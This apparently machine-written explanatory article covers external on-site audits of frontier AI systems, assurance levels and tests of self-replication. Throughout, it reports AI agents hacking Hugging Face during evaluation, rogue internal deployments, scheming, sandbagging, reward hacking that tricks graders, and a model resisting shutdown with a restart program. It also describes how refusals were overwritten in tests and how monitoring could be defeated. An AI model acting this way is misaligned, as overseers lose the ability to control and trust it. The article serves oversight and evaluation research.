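# External audits of frontier AI systems with on-site access

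## What is an external audit of a frontier AI system, and why ask for one on site?

In an external audit of a frontier AI system, a body outside the company uses non-public information to check the developer's systems, practices and safety claims. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build them. An audit is on site when the auditor works at the developer's premises, using its devices and internal systems. Researchers were asking for audits of this kind by 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators in.

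Developers of frontier AI systems currently judge the safety of their own products, for the most part. A developer chooses which dangers to test for, runs most of the tests, summarises them in a "system card" published with the release, and decides whether the results permit a release. Outsiders are involved late and briefly. They often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model but got four, so it cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20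 business days or more.

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and the product anyone can use. When a developer grants more access, it does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish.

### What there is to get access to

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model, so developers guard them. A large training run can take months, and the developer saves versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. An auditor can use a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability first appeared, which isn't possible with only the finished model.

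Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, and filters that block certain questions or answers are another. Safeguards complicate an audit because they hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to write an attack on a computer network may still be able to write it, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning.

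Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, though users often see only a summary of it. To do more than write, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can run programs and work on a task for hours. A poorly designed scaffold makes a capable model look weak. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

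Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can break into a server. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. If the model refuses, the auditor learns something about when it refuses but almost nothing about whether it could do the task. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which may show that it nearly complied. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. With fine-tuning access, the auditor can train the model to stop refusing and then test whether it can break into the server.

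*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model, because attacks that use its internals find failures more efficiently and fine-tuning brings out knowledge that ordinary questions don't reveal. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which includes materials such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, along with technical help from the developer's staff.

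### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation is a test of a model, but people confusingly use the word almost interchangeably with "audit". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and institutes, divides evaluations into "dangerous capability evaluations", which test what harm a model could do, and "alignment evaluations", which test whether it is inclined to do it. An auditor will want both, but no test of a model can establish whether the company followed its own safety policy, who saw a worrying result and overruled it, or how easily a thief could copy the weights.

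Red-teaming is narrower than either. A red team attacks a particular safeguard to find out where it fails. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes this distinction and also describes the methodology review, which is closer to an audit. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it the way a malicious user might, to estimate how dangerous it could become. Over several weeks, outside assessors reviewed the method and the evidence but did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations.

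A government inspector, unlike an external auditor, has statutory power to enter and demand documents. An auditor gains access by contract, or because a law requires the developer to admit one. A government institute that tests a model by agreement with the company therefore counts here as an outside evaluator.

Auditors can have deep access to a system without being on site. OpenAI has given outside groups early checkpoints, versions of models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the chain of thought, all of which can be shared remotely. Being on site matters for what is hard to share remotely, such as a developer's most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the developer show this material to a few members of the audit team, on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

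Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an audit finding that was accurate when it was made can mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer ongoing auditing to a single visit, with deep reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

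### The proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known demand for on-site audits. Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. The paper is short and mostly about other subjects, and the demand takes up two sentences.

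In the *Science* version, those sentences follow a complaint that recent policy went no further than having companies report the results of voluntary or loosely specified evaluations shortly before deployment. The paper says regulators "can and should" require developers to let outside auditors work on site, with comprehensive (white-box) access to the model and permission to fine-tune it, "from the start of model development". The auditors would look for dangerous capabilities such as autonomous self-replication, large-scale persuasion, breaking into computer systems, developing weapons (including autonomous ones), and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

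The last three are things a malicious person might want from a model. An earlier passage of the paper gives another reason to include self-replication and persuasion. An AI system with unintended goals might copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do, to escape human intervention. It might also win people's trust and influence decision-makers. Either ability would make a misbehaving system harder to stop.

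### The argument, and where people dispute it

The two sentences summarise an argument that is spread across the paper. Part of it is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has found a reason to delay a product, and it also controls what the public hears about the finding. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge if nobody stops them. Brundage and colleagues speak of firms "checking their own homework", a practice whose track record in other industries gives outsiders good reason to be sceptical.

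Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledges that developers have a conflict of interest when they report on their own safety. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his remark that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". There is little dispute that this conflict exists, but there is disagreement about how to fix it. An auditor who needs the developer's goodwill to get access also has a conflict of interest, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

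The case for audits "from the start of model development" is that developers can't foresee all of a large model's abilities, because they don't program them one by one. According to Bengio and colleagues, unforeseen abilities appear "spontaneously" as developers scale up their systems, and often come to light only after deployment. If that is right, a check in the last two weeks before release is too late to prevent some of the harm. By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and a thief may have had just as long to copy it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while undergoing an evaluation rather than serving customers.

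The word "spontaneously" is open to dispute, because an ability can seem to appear suddenly when evaluators count only finished tasks. If a task has twenty steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes it in about 1% of attempts, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it in about 36%. Scoring the steps separately would show steady improvement. This weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen the ability, but it barely weakens the case for early access, because evaluators need the checkpoints to score the steps.

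Bengio and colleagues hold that evaluations can demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out. A model that fails at a dangerous task might still have succeeded in a slightly different setting or after some fine-tuning. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the model behaves differently under observation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. These limits explain the demand for white-box and fine-tuning access, which gives the auditor evidence beyond the model's answers.

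Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get noisier as testing moves from a model to a system to many agents ("It's a mess"). If she is right, auditors with on-site access would still lack good tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, also doubts that results generalize far beyond the settings tested. Yet he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, so evaluators have evidently learned something with the access they had.

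Even if an audit needs deep access, the auditor does not necessarily have to be in the building. An evaluator in another city with access to the checkpoints, a version without safeguards and the unfiltered chain of thought already has much of what the 2023 proposal asks for. The case for working on site has to rest on what cannot or should not leave the company: the weights themselves, a training run in progress, internal records and conversations with staff. Access to computing infrastructure may be another reason. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss experiment rather than rerun it because runs of that size need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the big laboratories have. An auditor working on the company's own computers could, in principle, rerun the experiment.

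Bengio and colleagues think audits alone are not enough. They say it is unclear whether governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI systems reliably, so they put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks stay within set limits, built on claims that evidence could refute. Auditors would help the government judge that case and run independent tests. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry about government capacity, but they want a private profession of auditors, overseen by a body that accredits them and can revoke their accreditation.

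### The pledges of September 2026

For nearly three years, no leading developer took up the proposal, at least not in this form. Earlier in 2026, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, with a government agency able to block a model. The Decoder reported that he compared this to the regulator that inspects aircraft before they fly. In an essay published on 12 September, he instead drew a comparison with the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

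*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. Amodei was persuaded by AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and by the attack on Hugging Face. In the first of the essay's three proposed steps, every frontier company would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Unlike the other two steps, this one does not need agreement among companies or among governments, and Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

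According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could speak to employees directly. Anthropic could black out sensitive information in their reports, but not a finding merely because it looks bad. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the arrangement as permanent, with the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Amodei expects such people to be able to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims to do, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

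Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered on X the same day. In his post, which *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) prints in full, he called a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a "great idea" and promised that "we will do the same". He gave no terms but said OpenAI would have more to share soon.

These pledges differ from what Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023. That proposal concerns access to the model for people looking for dangerous capabilities, while Amodei's summary of his first step is mostly about the company's conduct. The summary mentions neither weights nor fine-tuning, and whether "employee-like" access includes them depends on which employees are meant. The proposal also called for a legal duty, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. Amodei does ask governments to require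 the same of his competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the underlying question is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that the company offering to lead the way was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

The details proved hard to settle. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing them into law.

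## What should an audit examine?

An evaluator with on-site access has to decide whether to examine the model, the product built around it, the company's practices, or all three. Customers use the product rather than the model alone, and the company's practices determine who can reach the weights and what happens when something goes wrong. An auditor who checks only one of these and draws conclusions about the whole company commits what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", because a finding that is true of one part can be misleading about the whole.

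### The model, the product and the company

An audit should test the model without its filters as well as the product. If the auditor tests only the product, its filters may block every dangerous request, and the auditor will report that it is safe. But a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters, and the audit reveals almost nothing about what that thief could do.

An audit that tests only the model can misjudge the risk of the product built on it. A product adds instructions, filters, tools and memory, and often software that routes requests among several models. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still cause the harm when it works through a long chain of steps inside a scaffold. The company can also change the product without changing the model, for instance by relaxing a filter or adding a tool. Testing only the model can sometimes overstate the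 risk, because good controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

An auditor who ignores the company's practices may miss its weakest point. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that defends its public service well but leaves its stored weights and training computers comparatively exposed. They note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. They also want auditors to examine how much computing hardware the company has and what the company uses it for, since an unannounced training run may account for much of the risk. Because a developer runs many models at once, a clean result for the flagship model is poor evidence that an internal tool with far broader permissions is safe.

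### From training to everyday use

Auditors can also examine the right thing too late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

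An audit should examine how the model was trained, because otherwise the auditor won't find out what the developer rewarded. A model might, for example, have learned to program on automatically graded tasks and earned full marks whenever it tricked the grader. The training records would show this, but an auditor who examined only the finished model could miss it, particularly if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

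The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model. An audit that began at release would miss this stage. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do without human help, assessed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running in ways the developers did not intend. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very robust.

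At release, the company may ship a later version than the one the auditor tested, or the same version with different filters. After release, some harms can appear only among the people who use the product. Brundage and colleagues list emotional dependence on a chatbot, which a two-week test before launch has little chance of finding. It can be just as hard to predict a system's usefulness from laboratory tests. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, cite an earlier METR trial in which programmers took longer over their tasks with AI tools than without them, contrary to expectations.

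### Starting from a claim

There are far more models, products, practices and stages than any team could examine, so an auditor needs a way to choose among them. In claim-based auditing, the developer states a safety claim, and the auditor works out what evidence would refute it and looks for that evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations this way.

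Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the idea to subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. According to Apollo, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
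- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to subvert.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A single logged attempt refutes the claim about internal deployment, but an empty log supports it only if the log covers every agent and the monitoring system would have recognised an attempt. Whether the system would have recognised one depends partly on whether the model's written reasoning still reliably reflects what it is doing. An auditor testing the claim therefore has to test the monitor too, for example by staging misbehaviour and seeing whether anyone notices.

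An auditor can establish little from a developer's claim alone. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to trust the company's account of the facts.

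If an audit only checks a developer's claims, the developer can abuse it by making only claims it expects to pass. Brundage and colleagues guard against this in their definition of frontier AI auditing. Their auditor verifies the company's claims and also evaluates its systems and practices against outside standards, such as regulations and industry best practice, so a danger is within scope even if the company has made no claims about it.

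### What a model can do and what it tends to do

"The model cannot do this" and "the model does not tend to do this" need different evidence. A single success refutes the first claim, so the auditor should use the strongest elicitation available when testing it.

A claim about a model's tendency is usually about how often it misbehaves under realistic conditions, and pushing the model hard can spoil the evidence for this. An auditor who fine-tunes a model until it deceives people has shown that it can deceive, but has learned very little about whether it would have done so without the fine-tuning. Better evidence comes from training records, realistic tests and logs of actual use.

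OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. The company combines fixed tests for known failures, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. In one of its studies, models that often engaged in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how someone will judge them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped show which models behaved better, even though they did not accurately predict how often models would respect warnings in real use.

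Redwood Research is more sceptical about what such tests can show. Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood argues that neither current capability evaluations nor "auditing games", in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, strongly support the reliability that such conclusions assume. It makes the same criticism of METR's Frontier Risk Report, so using an outside evaluator does not remove the problem. Claims about a model's tendencies here also depend on claims about its abilities, since a model could hide a bad tendency only if it were good at hiding things. Redwood thinks evaluators should justify their assumptions about covert abilities more carefully.

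METR's proposal starts from incidents, where there is at least some real misbehaviour to study. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which METR published in July 2026, sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wants investigators to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This evidence could help them judge whether the incident was isolated or part of a wider problem.

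An alignment assessment cannot consist only of investigating incidents, because an investigation depends on somebody having noticed the incident. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that in 2026 it aimed to start work on safety cases for alignment and to track unintended behaviour systematically over time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similarly broad assessment. Evaluators would look for deception and "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) throughout a model's life. They would also assess whether today's alignment methods are likely to keep working on more capable models. They would need access to internal models, training environments, agent logs and incident reports, and to the staff who can explain them. The paper's benchmark is the access that a senior alignment researcher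 at the company has.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to specify what an audit covers and how much to trust the result. It covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Brundage and his co-authors compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that didn't fit involved systems that were not frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, or did no very significant harm. They leave out slow changes to society as a whole, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and concentrate on models whose weights the developer keeps private.

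The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs below are the paper's estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main forms of access | Confidence in the conclusion | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents | No glaring problems found, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
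| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; complete safety cases; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Rests mainly on direct evidence; catches negligence but not a sophisticated cover-up | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Very likely to be right, barring very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
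| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The claim "this model cannot replicate itself" is too vague to refute, because its truth depends on the model's resources. A usable version might be: "Given a good scaffold, a rented server and two days, the model cannot get a working copy of itself running on a computer outside the company." Even this version mixes the question of how skilled the model is with the question of whether the company's security leaves the weights within its reach.

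At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks giving the model replication tasks with the filters off. The model fails them all, and the auditor reports finding no evidence of the ability in that time. A better scaffold might have changed the result. The auditor also has only the company's word that it doesn't have a more capable model internally.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's replication tests and uses information from inside the model to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The auditor also reads past incident reports for signs that an agent has tried to escape, and uses a statistical signature to check that the company is deploying the model it submitted for testing. The audit's conclusion covers that model quite well, but not systems outside the sample.

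With AAL-3 access, the auditor can examine every model and observe each large training run as it happens. If the company trains a stronger checkpoint or gives its agents new permissions, the earlier finding no longer applies and the auditor must repeat the tests. To address security, the auditor can also investigate whether an agent inside the company could access the model weights. A company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring.

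At AAL-4, auditors use hardware checks and tamper-evident records to account for the company's computing closely enough to find even fairly small hidden jobs. These could include a secret test by the company, or a copy of itself that the model had started on the company's own machines.

Even an audit at AAL-4 does not prove that a model lacks an ability. The higher levels mostly give the auditor more confidence that the company has hidden nothing. They do less to rule out the possibility that the model has the ability but nobody, including the company, has yet found how to bring it out.

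In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Can a small team cover all this?

There are few evaluators to do this work. The first embedded assessment at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, Charnock and colleagues report. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of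 about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports. A team this small that tried to cover four categories of risk across a whole company could check everything badly.

The usual reply is that auditors can set the scope of an audit according to risk. Charnock and colleagues would start with three areas they consider important and feasible to assess now: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and model alignment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for companies to embed several organisations, each expert in its own area. OpenAI did something similar in November when it gave four assessors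 separate focuses, as the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Auditors can also rotate the topics they review. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, which leaves the team free for other work in between.

This reply seems right but incomplete, since a narrow audit done properly is more useful than a broad one done on trust. But dividing the work among specialists brings back the abstraction error, because each may approve one part while the danger lies in how the parts fit together. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole. Rotation is also weaker if the company knows the timetable and can tidy up before each visit. Some unannounced checks would help, and Charnock and colleagues list them as an option.

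### What should trigger a new audit

Even where evaluators are present all year, Charnock and colleagues want serious incidents and "material changes" to prompt targeted investigations. Claim-based auditing offers a practical way to decide which changes are material. Auditors list the conditions each finding depends on and re-examine the finding when one of them no longer holds. For the claim about self-replication, the conditions would include the checkpoint, the scaffold, the agents' permissions and the security of the weights. More training or a new tool that lets agents rent servers would require auditors to re-examine the claim, but a change to the chatbot's tone probably would not.

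Near misses should also prompt a review of earlier findings. Brundage and colleagues draw the lesson from aviation and nuclear power that near misses are often early warnings. An agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment is therefore a reason to re-examine the claim that it could not succeed. Progress in AI can also make a finding outdated without any incident. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its spring assessment, and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

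## How is the ability to self-replicate tested?

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. Evaluators need a stricter definition to decide whether an attempt succeeded. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) counts an attempt as a success if the system autonomously creates "a running, separated copy of itself" on a device it can access, and the copy has the same functionality as the original.

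"Running" means that copying the file of model weights isn't enough. Someone also has to install software that loads the weights and answers queries, and then start the scaffold. "Separated" means that the copy keeps working after the original stops. The copy needs the same functionality, or it couldn't make further copies. A computer worm that took its instructions from a model on a company's servers wouldn't qualify, since the company could disable every copy by cutting off access to the model.

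People who steal a model's weights can also end up running a separate copy, but the model did none of the work, so the theft is evidence about the company's security and the thief's skill. Surviving an attempted shutdown isn't self-replication either. In a side experiment, Pan and colleagues told a model to prevent anyone from killing its process, and it installed a background program that restarted it when they tried. There was still only one system on one machine, and they could have stopped it by unplugging the machine.

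The ability to self-replicate matters to auditors partly because it undermines their other findings. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out that it is much harder to establish the limits of what a model can do once it can spread outside human control. An evaluator would have to consider what the model might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which could work on training a better successor.

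### The stages, and how evaluators imitate them

A model that a company keeps on its own servers would have to get through four stages to replicate in the outside world:

- Obtain its own weights, which the company guards.
- Obtain computers to run on, which usually takes money.
- Install a working copy on those computers.
- Keep the copy running while people try to find it and shut it down.

If a developer has published a model's weights, a copy of the model can download them instead of stealing them. Kinniment and colleagues test for an ability they call "autonomous replication and adaptation", which consists of making money, buying computing power, installing and improving oneself on new systems, and changing strategy when one fails. They leave out theft of the weights because they wanted a result that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked.

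Evaluators can't responsibly test any of this by releasing a model onto the internet, so they use substitutes. Outside testers seldom have the weights of a closed model, so they give the agent the weights of a freely available model and ask it to install those. They also build imitation banks, cloud providers and email inboxes, and run the whole test on an isolated network. Each substitute makes the result a little less informative. An imitation service may be easier to use than the real one, or so crude that the model recognises the test, and an isolated network usually has nobody defending it.

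Evaluators generally score each stage separately, because a model that fails at the last step is much closer to succeeding than one that fails at the first. They also repeat each task, since the same model can take a different route every time. A common measure is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. A model can therefore score 50% even if it succeeds in only about 7% of attempts. That success rate would make it useless for most jobs, but even one successful replication could do harm.

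### The tests of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, which later became METR, built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password on a computer. Harder ones included installing an open model on a rented server, writing a script to restart the agent after a crash, and carrying out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The researchers chose tasks they considered easier than real replication, so an agent that could replicate should have completed most or all of them.

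All four agents found the password. At least one agent completed each of three other simple tasks, such as making a phone call through an online service, but none completed any of the remaining eight. The agents often made sensible plans but failed through basic mistakes. One made up the names and email addresses of employees it was supposed to look up. In the phishing task, an agent researched a different person with the same name as the student. Another, while working on the restart script, issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if the scaffold had been running on that machine.

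Human overseers watched the runs, checked actions that would affect the real world, intercepted the phishing emails and decided how the student would have replied. When a model refused to go on, they replaced its refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. They did this to measure what the agents could do, whether or not they were willing. In one phishing run, they replaced ten refusals.

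Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the tests could not rule out the ability in agents in the near future. Better scaffolds or fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might help agents do more. For example, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although the training in between was meant to make it helpful and harmless. Kinniment and colleagues also did not think their results gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless someone tested those models partway through training.

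### The Fudan experiments

OpenAI and Google DeepMind later ran similar tests on their own models, and by the end of 2024 both had reported that the models failed at most of the important steps. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai disagreed that AI was far from self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two agents built on models with publicly downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device and gave it ten trials. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine and the Llama agent in five, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the agent responded to a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down the server running its own model.

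In March 2025 the team published a larger study of 32 models, with ten trials each. This time the agent had to copy itself into a separate container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine. It had to pass a login check, transfer its files, and start the model and the scaffold. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting within the time limit, which was two hours for the larger models. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, according to the paper's abstract and results, although the figure in its discussion section is nine. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended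 to replicate more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

In those trials, the researchers arguably supplied the hardest parts. They gave the agent the weights in a folder on its own machine and included the target's login details in the instruction. The trials therefore test the installation stage thoroughly but barely test the other stages.

Pan and colleagues reply that obtaining resources and replicating are separate abilities that evaluators can test independently. They also argue that the set-up is realistic, because people already give agents access to other machines to help manage them, and an agent might come across a password in a file it has to read. A malicious person could also supply whatever the agent lacks and tell it to start copying itself.

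This is a good reply for open-weight models, whose weights are available to everyone, but not for closed models, where getting the weights past the company's defences may be the hardest step. The phrase "surpassed the red line" is also an overstatement. One of the red lines the team cites, from a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, is that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", but in the main trials a human had ordered the copy and provided the key.

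The studies showed how much a negative result can depend on elicitation. Fairly weak models carried out a complete installation, while OpenAI had reported that its stronger o1 model left major parts of comparable tasks undone, sometimes by installing an easier model than the one specified. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the developers' scaffolds. The tasks also differed (one of OpenAI's required the agent to authenticate requests through the Bitcoin network), so the results aren't directly comparable. Outsiders couldn't determine whether the scaffolds were responsible, because the developers had not published enough detail about them. An auditor with access to the developer's test set-up could have run both scaffolds on both models.

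### RepliBench

*RepliBench* (2025) is a broader set of tests that covers the stages the Fudan trials left out. It comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from a disaster to the events needed to cause it. It started from an AI system spreading across the internet, identified four groups of abilities this would require, and divided them into 20 families of tasks. These contain 65 individual tasks by the institute's main count, though a figure caption gives 86.

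| Group | Example of a task family | How the models did in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining weights | Get a set of weights onto another server despite security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider; pass an identity check | Good with cloud providers and cryptocurrency; failed the identity check completely |
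| Replicating onto computers | Set up copies across a network that can then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Coordinate a network of machines according to a fixed specification | Struggled to build robust, lasting set-ups from scratch |

The institute tested seven models in an isolated environment, with simulated services wherever possible. The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when the institute counted only the hardest variant of each. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies that model as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

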